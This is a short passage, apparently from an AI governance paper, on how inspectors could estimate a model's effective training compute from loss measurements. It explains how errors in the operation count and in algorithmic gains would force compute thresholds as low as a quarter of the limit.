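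Inspectors would need accurate loss measurements to estimate effective compute within a factor of two. With a scaling exponent of 0.1, a 7% error in the loss above the floor changes the estimate twofold. That precision looks feasible for a finished model if the reference curve is reliable. A forecast made before training is less certain because the operation count and the gain from better algorithms each have their own error. If each could be too low by a factor of two, inspectors would have to reject any run whose estimated effective compute was more than a quarter of the limit. Measurement error would then leave honest developers with only a quarter of their allowance, which gives them a good reason to let inspectors see their logs.
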